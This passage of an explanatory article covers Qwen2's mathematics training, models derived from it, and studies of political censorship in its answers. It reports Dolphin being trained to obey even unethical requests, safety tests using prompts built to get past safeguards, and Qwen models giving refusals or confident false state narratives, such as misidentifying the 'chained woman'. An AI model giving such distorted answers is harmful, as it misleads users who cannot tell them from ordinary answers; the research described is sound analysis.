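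The team then used the reward model to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. The current model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team kept the highest-scoring solutions that reached the correct answer. Problems written by a model had no known answer, so the team first used a weighted vote among the solutions to decide which answer was probably correct.

**Reinforcement learning.** The last stage was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to one problem and learns from how they compare. The reward for each answer combines the reward model's score *r*ₘ with a check of the final result, *r*ᵥ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

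reward = σ(0.5 × *r*ₘ) + (*r*ᵥ − 1)

Right answers therefore always get a reward between 0 and 1, and wrong answers get one between −1 and 0. The reward model can rank right answers among themselves and wrong answers among themselves, but it can't put a wrong answer above a right one. GRPO then converts each reward into an "advantage", *A*, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

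Suppose a group has four answers. The two right ones have reward-model scores of 2 and 0, and the two wrong ones have 0 and −2. Their rewards are 0.73, 0.50, −0.50 and −0.73, and their advantages are 1.17, 0.80, −0.80 and −1.17. Training makes the tokens of the first two answers more likely and those of the last two less likely. For each token it maximises

min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

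where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ within a small distance ε of 1. Once a good token has become more likely by that margin, raising it further earns nothing, which prevents sudden large changes. A small penalty also keeps the model close to its starting point. The older PPO algorithm needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used groups of 32 answers. They chose problems that the fine-tuned models solved in two to five out of eight attempts, since a model has little to learn from problems it always or never solves.

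### What the mathematics training achieved

The gains were largest in the smallest model:

| Test | Qwen2-1.5B | Math-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | Math-7B | Qwen2-72B | Math-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, base models | 21.7 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 60.5 |
| MATH, instruct models | 25.1 | 69.4 | 52.9 | 75.1 | 69.0 | 84.0 |
| OlympiadBench, instruct models | 4.1 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 38.2 | 33.2 | 43.0 |
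| MMLU science and technology, instruct models | 46.2 | 54.9 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 84.4 | 79.9 |

The 72B mathematics base model's score on MATH is uncertain by one point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues list 60.5 in their results, but in their introduction they say the next generation's score of 66.8 is 5.3 points higher, which implies 61.5.

On MATH, Qwen2-Math-1.5B-Instruct slightly outscored the general Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a model almost 50 times its size. Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct also beat GPT-4o, which scored 81.1. Specialising lowered the two larger models' scores by more than four points on MMLU's science and technology questions, which require knowledge as well as calculation. The instruct models improved on Chinese mathematics tests, even though their later training used only English problems.

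The 30 problems of AIME 2024 were much harder. Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct solved six with one answer per problem, and 11 when the reward model picked from 256 answers to each. GPT-4 Turbo had solved one and Claude 3 Opus two. More answers didn't always help. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, an easier competition, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct solved 29 when the reward model picked from 64 answers and 28 when it picked from 256. A larger pool contains more right answers, but also more wrong ones that the reward model may score higher.

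These tests check only final answers, as did the labels used to train the reward model. A correct answer can rest on a flawed argument, as in some of the sample solutions that Qwen published. One problem asks for the smallest number of cubes that add up to 2002²⁰⁰². The model correctly answered four, but it proved only that fewer than four can't work, not that four are enough. Another solution relies on the claim that a number and the sum of its digits are always both odd or both even, which is false for 10. The team said the series could solve simple competition problems but did not vouch for the reasoning.

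### Dolphin: a chatbot trained not to refuse

Outside developers could start from either the base or the instruct models. Qwen recommends training the base models further rather than using them directly to generate text. Eric Hartford, Lucas Atkins and Fernando Fernandes trained the base version of Qwen2-72B to make a chatbot that would comply with almost any request. Starting from the base model meant they didn't have to undo the refusals taught in Alibaba's instruction training.

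In *Dolphin 2.9.2 Qwen2 72B*, Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes explain that they removed refusals and what they considered bias from their training data, some of which GPT-4 had written. They trained on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors and updated only selected parts of the network, changing each kind of weight matrix in fewer than half of the 80 layers. They warn that the model will obey even unethical requests and advise anyone offering it as a service to add safeguards. Dolphin remains under the Qianwen agreement.

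Dolphin averaged 32.00 on the new leaderboard, about 10 points below Qwen2-72B-Instruct. It scored slightly higher than Alibaba's model on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge (49.52 against 48.92), but much lower on IFEval, which tests instruction-following (40.38 against 79.89). Dolphin kept the base model's knowledge, but its instruction training was much weaker than Alibaba's on these tests. People who chose it presumably wanted fewer refusals, which the leaderboard didn't measure.

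### NVLM and Molmo: models that read images

Nvidia started from the instruct model instead. Its NVLM models answer questions about images, charts and documents. In NVLM-D, a separate network called a vision encoder turns an image into vectors, and a small connecting network converts these into the form the language model uses for words, so the model can process image and text together.

Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) chose Qwen2-72B-Instruct as their default language model in *NVLM*. They argue that a model that reads images needs to follow instructions, so an instruct model is a better starting point than a base model. They don't say why they preferred Qwen2 to Llama 3.

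Training on images often makes a language model worse at text, but NVLM-D averaged 84.1 on four text tests, including MATH and HumanEval, 4.3 points higher than Qwen2. Dai and colleagues credit the high-quality text and the many mathematics problems with images that they included in the training. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, NVLM-D scored 853 and GPT-4o 736, though GPT-4o was well ahead on university-level questions with images (69.1 against 59.7).

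Molmo, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), offers better evidence about the choice of language model. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark et al., 2024) describes several versions trained on the same image data with nearly the same settings but different language models. One used Qwen2 7B, another used Qwen2 72B, and the others used Ai2's own OLMo models, whose training data is public.

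Ai2 wanted to show that a strong model could be trained without data generated by closed image-reading models. It asked people to describe images aloud for 60 to 90 seconds, which produced longer descriptions than typing, and collected captions for 712,000 images this way. The versions built on Qwen2 were less open than the rest of the project because Alibaba had not released Qwen2's training data.

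The trade-off made the most sense at the largest size. Molmo-72B had the highest average on the academic tests and ranked second to GPT-4o when people compared answers. The largest OLMo model in the project had only 7 billion parameters, so Ai2 needed another developer's language model to build anything larger. At 7B the case for Qwen2 was weaker, because the OLMo and Qwen2 versions both ranked between GPT-4V and GPT-4o. Deitke and colleagues didn't test another 72B language model, so the larger model's success may be due more to its size than to anything particular to Qwen2.

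### Topping the leaderboard by repeating layers

In mid-2024 David Noel Ng, a developer in Munich, took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard with RYS-XLarge, a model he made without any training of his own. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes how he started from calme-2.1-qwen2-72b, a version of Qwen2-72B fine-tuned by another developer, MaziyarPanahi. He then repeated a block of seven layers in the middle of the network, so that text passes through those weights twice. Each layer has about 0.88 billion parameters, so the copies raise the total from about 73 to 79 billion.

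RYS-XLarge averaged 44.75 across six tests, compared with 42.49 for Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Almost half of that difference came from MuSR, the test with murder mysteries, where the score rose from 17.17 to 23.72. Some of the gain over Alibaba's model must come from MaziyarPanahi's fine-tuning in calme-2.1. Ng, whose Hugging Face account is dnhkng, lists an average improvement of 2.61% over calme-2.1 itself.

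dnhkng (2026), in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, reports that repeating one layer did nothing and repeating too many made the model worse. Ng suspects that pre-training creates groups of layers that only work as a unit. That would explain the pattern, but it is a hypothesis drawn from test scores. He also recalls an improvement on every leaderboard test, whereas his model card from 2024 lists a 2.05% drop on one of them.

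MaziyarPanahi fine-tuned RYS-XLarge in turn and took over first place. In 2026 the top four models were still descendants of Ng's, but the leaderboard had closed in March 2025, so their ranking is little evidence of how they compare with newer models. Ng's experiment illustrates a reason to choose open-weight models in general. He could rearrange the network on two gaming graphics cards, which he couldn't have done with a model available only through a company's servers.

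Language coverage gave developers another reason to consider Qwen2, at least for some tasks. In Qwen's tests of the base models, Qwen2-7B scored 57.5 on multilingual mathematics problems, compared with 36.3 for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher in translation, at 31.9 to Qwen2-7B's 31.5.

### Downloads and successors

The 7B model has been far more popular than the 72B model. In August 2026, Hugging Face showed 220,669 downloads in the previous month for the Qwen2-7B base model and 11,828 for Qwen2-72B. It also listed 50 public demo apps using the smaller model and 12 using the larger. The 7B model's permissive licence may have contributed to this gap, but hardware requirements probably matter more, since the 72B model needs about ten times as much memory.

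People also download Qwen2 from other sites, such as Ollama, which has counted about 4 million downloads across all sizes. That is a running total, so it can't be compared directly with Hugging Face's monthly figures. Neither figure shows how many people use Qwen2, because an automated system may download the same model many times and a company can download it once and serve millions of people. The figures for the two base models also leave out the instruct models and derived models such as Dolphin. Totals for the whole Qwen family are no substitute, because they include later, more popular generations.

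Alibaba replaced Qwen2 with Qwen2.5 after three months. The licence file that Qwen (2024) added to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct dates from 18 September 2024. Qwen2.5 came in seven sizes, including models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which Qwen2 had lacked. Qwen2-Math lost its lead just as quickly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 83.6 on MATH, almost matching the 84.0 of Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct with about a tenth of the parameters. The newer model was trained partly on text generated by Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct.

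Alibaba also relaxed its licence. The later Qwen agreement recorded by ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, keeps the limit of 100 million users but allows developers to train other models on Qwen's output under certain conditions. Alibaba still licenses its smaller and larger models differently. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that in August 2026 the company released a 27-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0 and placed licensing limits on a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Much stronger Qwen models are now available for new projects, so many of Qwen2-7B's remaining downloads probably come from existing software and from researchers who need the model used in earlier experiments.

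## What does Qwen2 refuse or distort, and do derived models inherit it?

Qwen2-7B-Instruct refuses many questions about Chinese politics asked in English. In Chinese, it answers more of them, but often gives the Chinese government's account and sometimes says something false. Users can recognize a refusal, but official accounts and false claims look like ordinary answers, and counting only refusals misses both. Dolphin, the chatbot built from a Qwen2 base model, showed little of this behaviour, while several models derived from other Qwen generations kept some of it.

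### What Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require services to "adhere to the socialist core values" and forbid content that incites subversion or secession, or that damages the national image. A technical standard of February 2024, which Alibaba helped to draft, turned these principles into tests. According to *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025), a developer needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In a test with at least 300 of each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. It must also give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a broader sample of more than 1,000 questions.

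A model that refused every question touching on politics could therefore fail. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, reports similar thresholds under the current standard, in force since November 2025. A model can pass the main test either by refusing or by answering within the approved limits.

Both the Measures and the 2024 standard apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't bind someone who downloads Qwen2 and runs it in another country. They can still affect how that person's copy behaves. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restriction trained into the weights is present in every copy, unlike a filter in a company's own software, which affects only that company's service.

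An early comparison of Alibaba's models suggests that both layers matter. In early 2024, before Qwen2's release, Yu questioned Alibaba's model for *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, using versions on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, where Chinese rules apply more strictly. When given the statement that governments should not punish people for mocking national leaders, the Hugging Face version called free expression a fundamental right, while the ModelScope version said the answer depended on the political system. But the model sometimes gave the opposite answer when Yu repeated a question in the same language, so single answers are weak evidence.

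Because the Qwen team kept its safety principles unpublished, the link between the rules and Qwen2's behaviour is an inference from the model's answers.

### Lin's test of Qwen2-7B-Instruct

The most detailed account of those answers is Leonard Lin's *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (2024). Lin, who trains Japanese-language models, wanted to know whether Qwen2 was suitable for fine-tuning. He asked ChatGPT and Claude to suggest subjects that a Chinese model might refuse, and to vary the wording. He put the questions to Qwen2-7B-Instruct on his own computer and kept about 95 that it reliably refused in English. He then asked them again in Simplified Chinese, using translations by Claude.

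The refused questions concerned the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, less famous protests, the Uyghurs, civil rights, and ways around the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Lin also wrote a smaller set of matching questions on subjects unrelated to China, and the model answered those.

In Chinese, the model refused over 80% fewer of the same questions, but it was no more informative. When Lin asked how Chinese citizens avoid the censorship of sensitive numbers, it replied that evading censorship was immoral and illegal. When he asked about independent media, it warned him that his words might be false and unlawful, then declined to discuss politics.

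**Taiwan.** The model's answers about Taiwan varied with the wording of the question, which Willison (2024) took as a sign that it is very sensitive to differences in prompts. When asked in English about Taiwan's political status, it replied that "Taiwan has never been a country, but an inseparable part of China". When asked only for general information about Taiwan, it described an island that had governed itself since 1949 and had complex relations with China.

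**Xinjiang.** Lin asked three times in English what was happening to the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where most of them live. One answer defended the government's measures as necessary against terrorism and extremism. Another described job programmes and better healthcare, and conceded only "challenges and complexities". The third time, the model refused to answer. When he asked about the detention camps, it always refused in English, but in Chinese it said the camps were a complete lie spread by people who wanted to hold back China's development.

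In 2022 a trafficked woman, known as the "chained woman", was found chained in a hut in rural China. The model refused to explain the case in English. In Chinese it gave a false answer that a reader unfamiliar with the case would have had no reason to doubt: it identified her as Liu Qiao'er, a woman who had resisted an arranged marriage around the 1930s, and praised her as an inspiration for social reform.

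Lin regards the last answer as censorship, but the model may also have lacked the information. A model with 7 billion parameters gets many facts wrong, and its training data may have included little about the case. The English refusal suggests that the model classified the subject as sensitive, but not that it had learned the true story and withheld it.

The study has one tester and one model size, and it compares Qwen2 with no non-Chinese model. Lin's choice of questions also exaggerates the language gap. Suppose a model refuses 30% of sensitive questions in each language, independently. If a tester keeps only the questions refused in English, the model will refuse all of them in English and 30% in Chinese. That looks like a 70% drop, although the model treats the languages alike. Refusals in the two languages are probably related, because both depend on the subject, so some of Lin's gap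 is likely to be real, but its size is unreliable.

### A larger test in Chinese

Ito and Takaguchi provide the best figure for how often Qwen2 refuses in Chinese. They asked 25 models 300 questions in Simplified Chinese from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published in August 2024. The questions came from the sections on overthrowing the state, harming national security or image, and splitting the country. A program searched the responses for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot answer", and hedges, such as "as an AI language model".

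| Model | Share refused or hedged |
|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 64.0% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 62.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 14B and 32B | 29.7%, 62.7% and 44.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 65.7% |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Chinese) | 5.0% |
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 1.3% and 21.3% |
| Four Japanese models derived from Qwen | 0%, 0%, 11.0% and 35.7% |

Ito and Takaguchi don't say whether their "Qwen 2 7B" was the base or the instruct version. Almost all of its 59.3% were outright refusals. Only 1.7% of its answers contained a hedging phrase, compared with 46.7% for Qwen1.5 7B.

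This seems to contradict Lin, who saw few refusals in Chinese, but most of his questions asked for information. Several of the published examples from the Chinese test set instead ask for help with something harmful, such as using false information to build support for Uyghur independence. A model may refuse that request because it involves disinformation, regardless of politics. The test set also leaves out some of the most censored subjects, including Tiananmen and the names of Chinese leaders. And because the program searched only for set phrases, a model could repeat the official line in every answer and still score 0%.

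### Why studies disagree about English and Chinese

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) found more refusals in Chinese than in English. They put 145 questions to nine models, each in up to 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Their four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek, so they did not test any version of Qwen.

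When asked questions in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, and the American models at most 2.8%. The gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages, and it shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu conclude that training data alone can't explain the gap between Chinese and American models, but they don't claim to have proved that regulation caused it.

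In the same study, completely inaccurate answers made up about 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' answers and 6% to 10% of the others'. Some disputed the question, while others left out key facts or invented new ones. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The two ranges overlap, which is a reason not to assume that every false answer is censorship.

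Models can also acquire a political slant without anyone intending it. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) tested seven American models, but no Qwen model, with the same prompts in Simplified characters and in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They asked ten times about each of 582 censored keywords, 500 dissidents and 65 other sensitive subjects, and used 491 ordinary nouns as a control.

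Every model showed some sign of what the researchers call censorship bias, a slant learned from censored text. Answers in Simplified characters tended to be more neutral and those in Traditional characters more opinionated. Yet the models together refused more often in Traditional characters, 9,835 times against 7,850, so a higher refusal rate in one script doesn't mean that answers in that script match Beijing's positions more closely. Sexual terms drew the most refusals, which shows how ordinary safety training can affect such counts.

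China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (2025) found that answers in English were the closest to the Chinese government's line. The research group asked Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct whether negative international opinion about China was a national security risk, three times each in English, Chinese and Danish. In Chinese and Danish, the model answered in detail and recommended managing public opinion. In English, it avoided the question all three times and blamed criticism on misinformation or deliberate smears. Nine answers to one question can't establish a general pattern, but they show that a model isn't always more open in English.

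Several differences between these studies help to explain the conflicting results:

- **What counts as a refusal.** Liu and colleagues tested ten models and found that Chinese ones shifted from refusing to deflecting when prompted in Chinese. A study that counts only refusals would then find the models more open in Chinese. Keyword counts differ too. Pan and Xu set a limit of 100 characters on the replies they counted as refusals, and Ito and Takaguchi did not.
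- **Where the model runs.** Lin ran Qwen2 on his own computer, with no company filter in between, while Pan and Xu used online interfaces. According to Yu, the filters on Chinese platforms are more sensitive to Chinese words, which would add refusals in Chinese that don't come from the weights.
- **Which questions and models they chose.** *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that Qwen refused most often in Arabic, as did DeepSeek and the French model Mistral. Some of those refusals may simply mean that a model didn't know the person.

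Only Lin compared Qwen2's own answers in English and Chinese. His study is good evidence that the kind of answer changes with the language, but a proper comparison of refusal rates would need questions chosen without first looking at the model's answers.

### Alibaba's own safety tests

Alibaba's published safety results don't settle the matter, because they cover crime, fraud, pornography and privacy but not politics. The Qwen team collected prompts that tend to get past a model's safeguards, tested them in several languages and reported the share of harmful answers:

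| Category | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 22.91% | 23.63% | 33.82% |
| Privacy | 2.47% | 3.37% | 15.03% |
| Fraud | 2.41% | 3.40% | 8.49% |
| Illegal activity | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.87% |

The June announcement cited a significance test and called Qwen2 comparable to GPT-4 on safety, but the July technical report says Qwen2 performed better. "Comparable" fits the table better, since the two models are never more than one percentage point apart and the report doesn't give the number of prompts. Qwen2's advantage over Mixtral is much clearer. The team acknowledged that Qwen2 could still improve, especially on pornography.

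A low score in this table is good because the model should refuse these prompts. Political questions need a different test. A model that refuses to explain what happened in 1989 withholds information, and one that confidently gives a false answer does worse, but neither response would raise any score in the table.

### What derived models inherit

Whether a derived model inherits these problems seems to depend largely on whether its developer starts from the base or the instruct model. Hartford and colleagues trained the Dolphin versions of Qwen2 from the base models, and Lin observed that these versions didn't seem to have significant problems, and perhaps had none. He gave no refusal counts for them and warned that pre-training could also have introduced problems.

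Research on the next generation supports his view that the behaviour comes mainly from post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the Qwen2.5 base model to reproduce the instruct model's internal activity on harmless prompts. The match carried over to other subjects but not to politically sensitive topics about China. The same procedure produced no such gap with Llama 2.

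A base model isn't necessarily neutral, though. Qwen2's pre-training data already included many instructions with answers, and Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that censored web text can slant a model by itself.

Reducing refusals in an instruct model does not remove the official narrative. Lin found this with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) found the same with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the status of Taiwan.

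Two of the four Japanese models in Ito and Takaguchi's test never refused or hedged, and a manual check confirmed that they had lost much of the political behaviour. The other two still answered in Beijing's terms, calling Taiwan an inseparable part of China and the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. All four had been further pre-trained on Japanese text, so that training alone can't explain the difference. None of the 19 Japanese derivatives that Ito and Takaguchi identified was built on Qwen2.

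For *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5-based model from the Japanese company Abeja. Asked in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, the model listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials, and in one answer it described itself as "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". It also named Alibaba Cloud as its developer. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, a Ugandan chatbot fine-tuned from Qwen3 repeats Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softens criticism of Uganda's own government.

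These cases make it plausible that models built on Qwen2's instruct versions, such as Nvidia's NVLM, inherit its refusals and distortions, but they don't measure how much. A developer who needs reliable answers about China would have to test the derived model, checking both what it says and how often it refuses.

### Later Qwen models

Later Qwen generations have not become steadily more or less restrictive. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could discuss the Tiananmen massacre in several languages but followed the Chinese government's line on religious freedom and on human rights in Tibet. A larger Qwen3 model refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. In English, the Qwen3 model aggressively defended the government's actions in Xinjiang, while in Thai and Hindi it cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

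Qwen3's answers are also slanted on less sensitive subjects. In China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), the model gave an entirely positive answer about China's international reputation, but Pew Research Center polling shows that views of China are broadly negative, though recently improving.

In April 2026, CEIAS tested Qwen 3.5 with the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, in English and Mandarin. Another AI model, Claude, scored how far statements about China displaced the answer. On the ten most affected topics, such statements affected an average of 24% of answers from four Chinese models in English and 59% in Mandarin. Qwen's rate was about 14% in both languages. However, it was the strictest of the four on Taiwan, failing to give a useful answer to 97.5% of the questions about it. It responded even to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine by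 stating that the island belongs to China. CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies. Some of these companies may add their own instructions, so a downloaded copy might behave differently.
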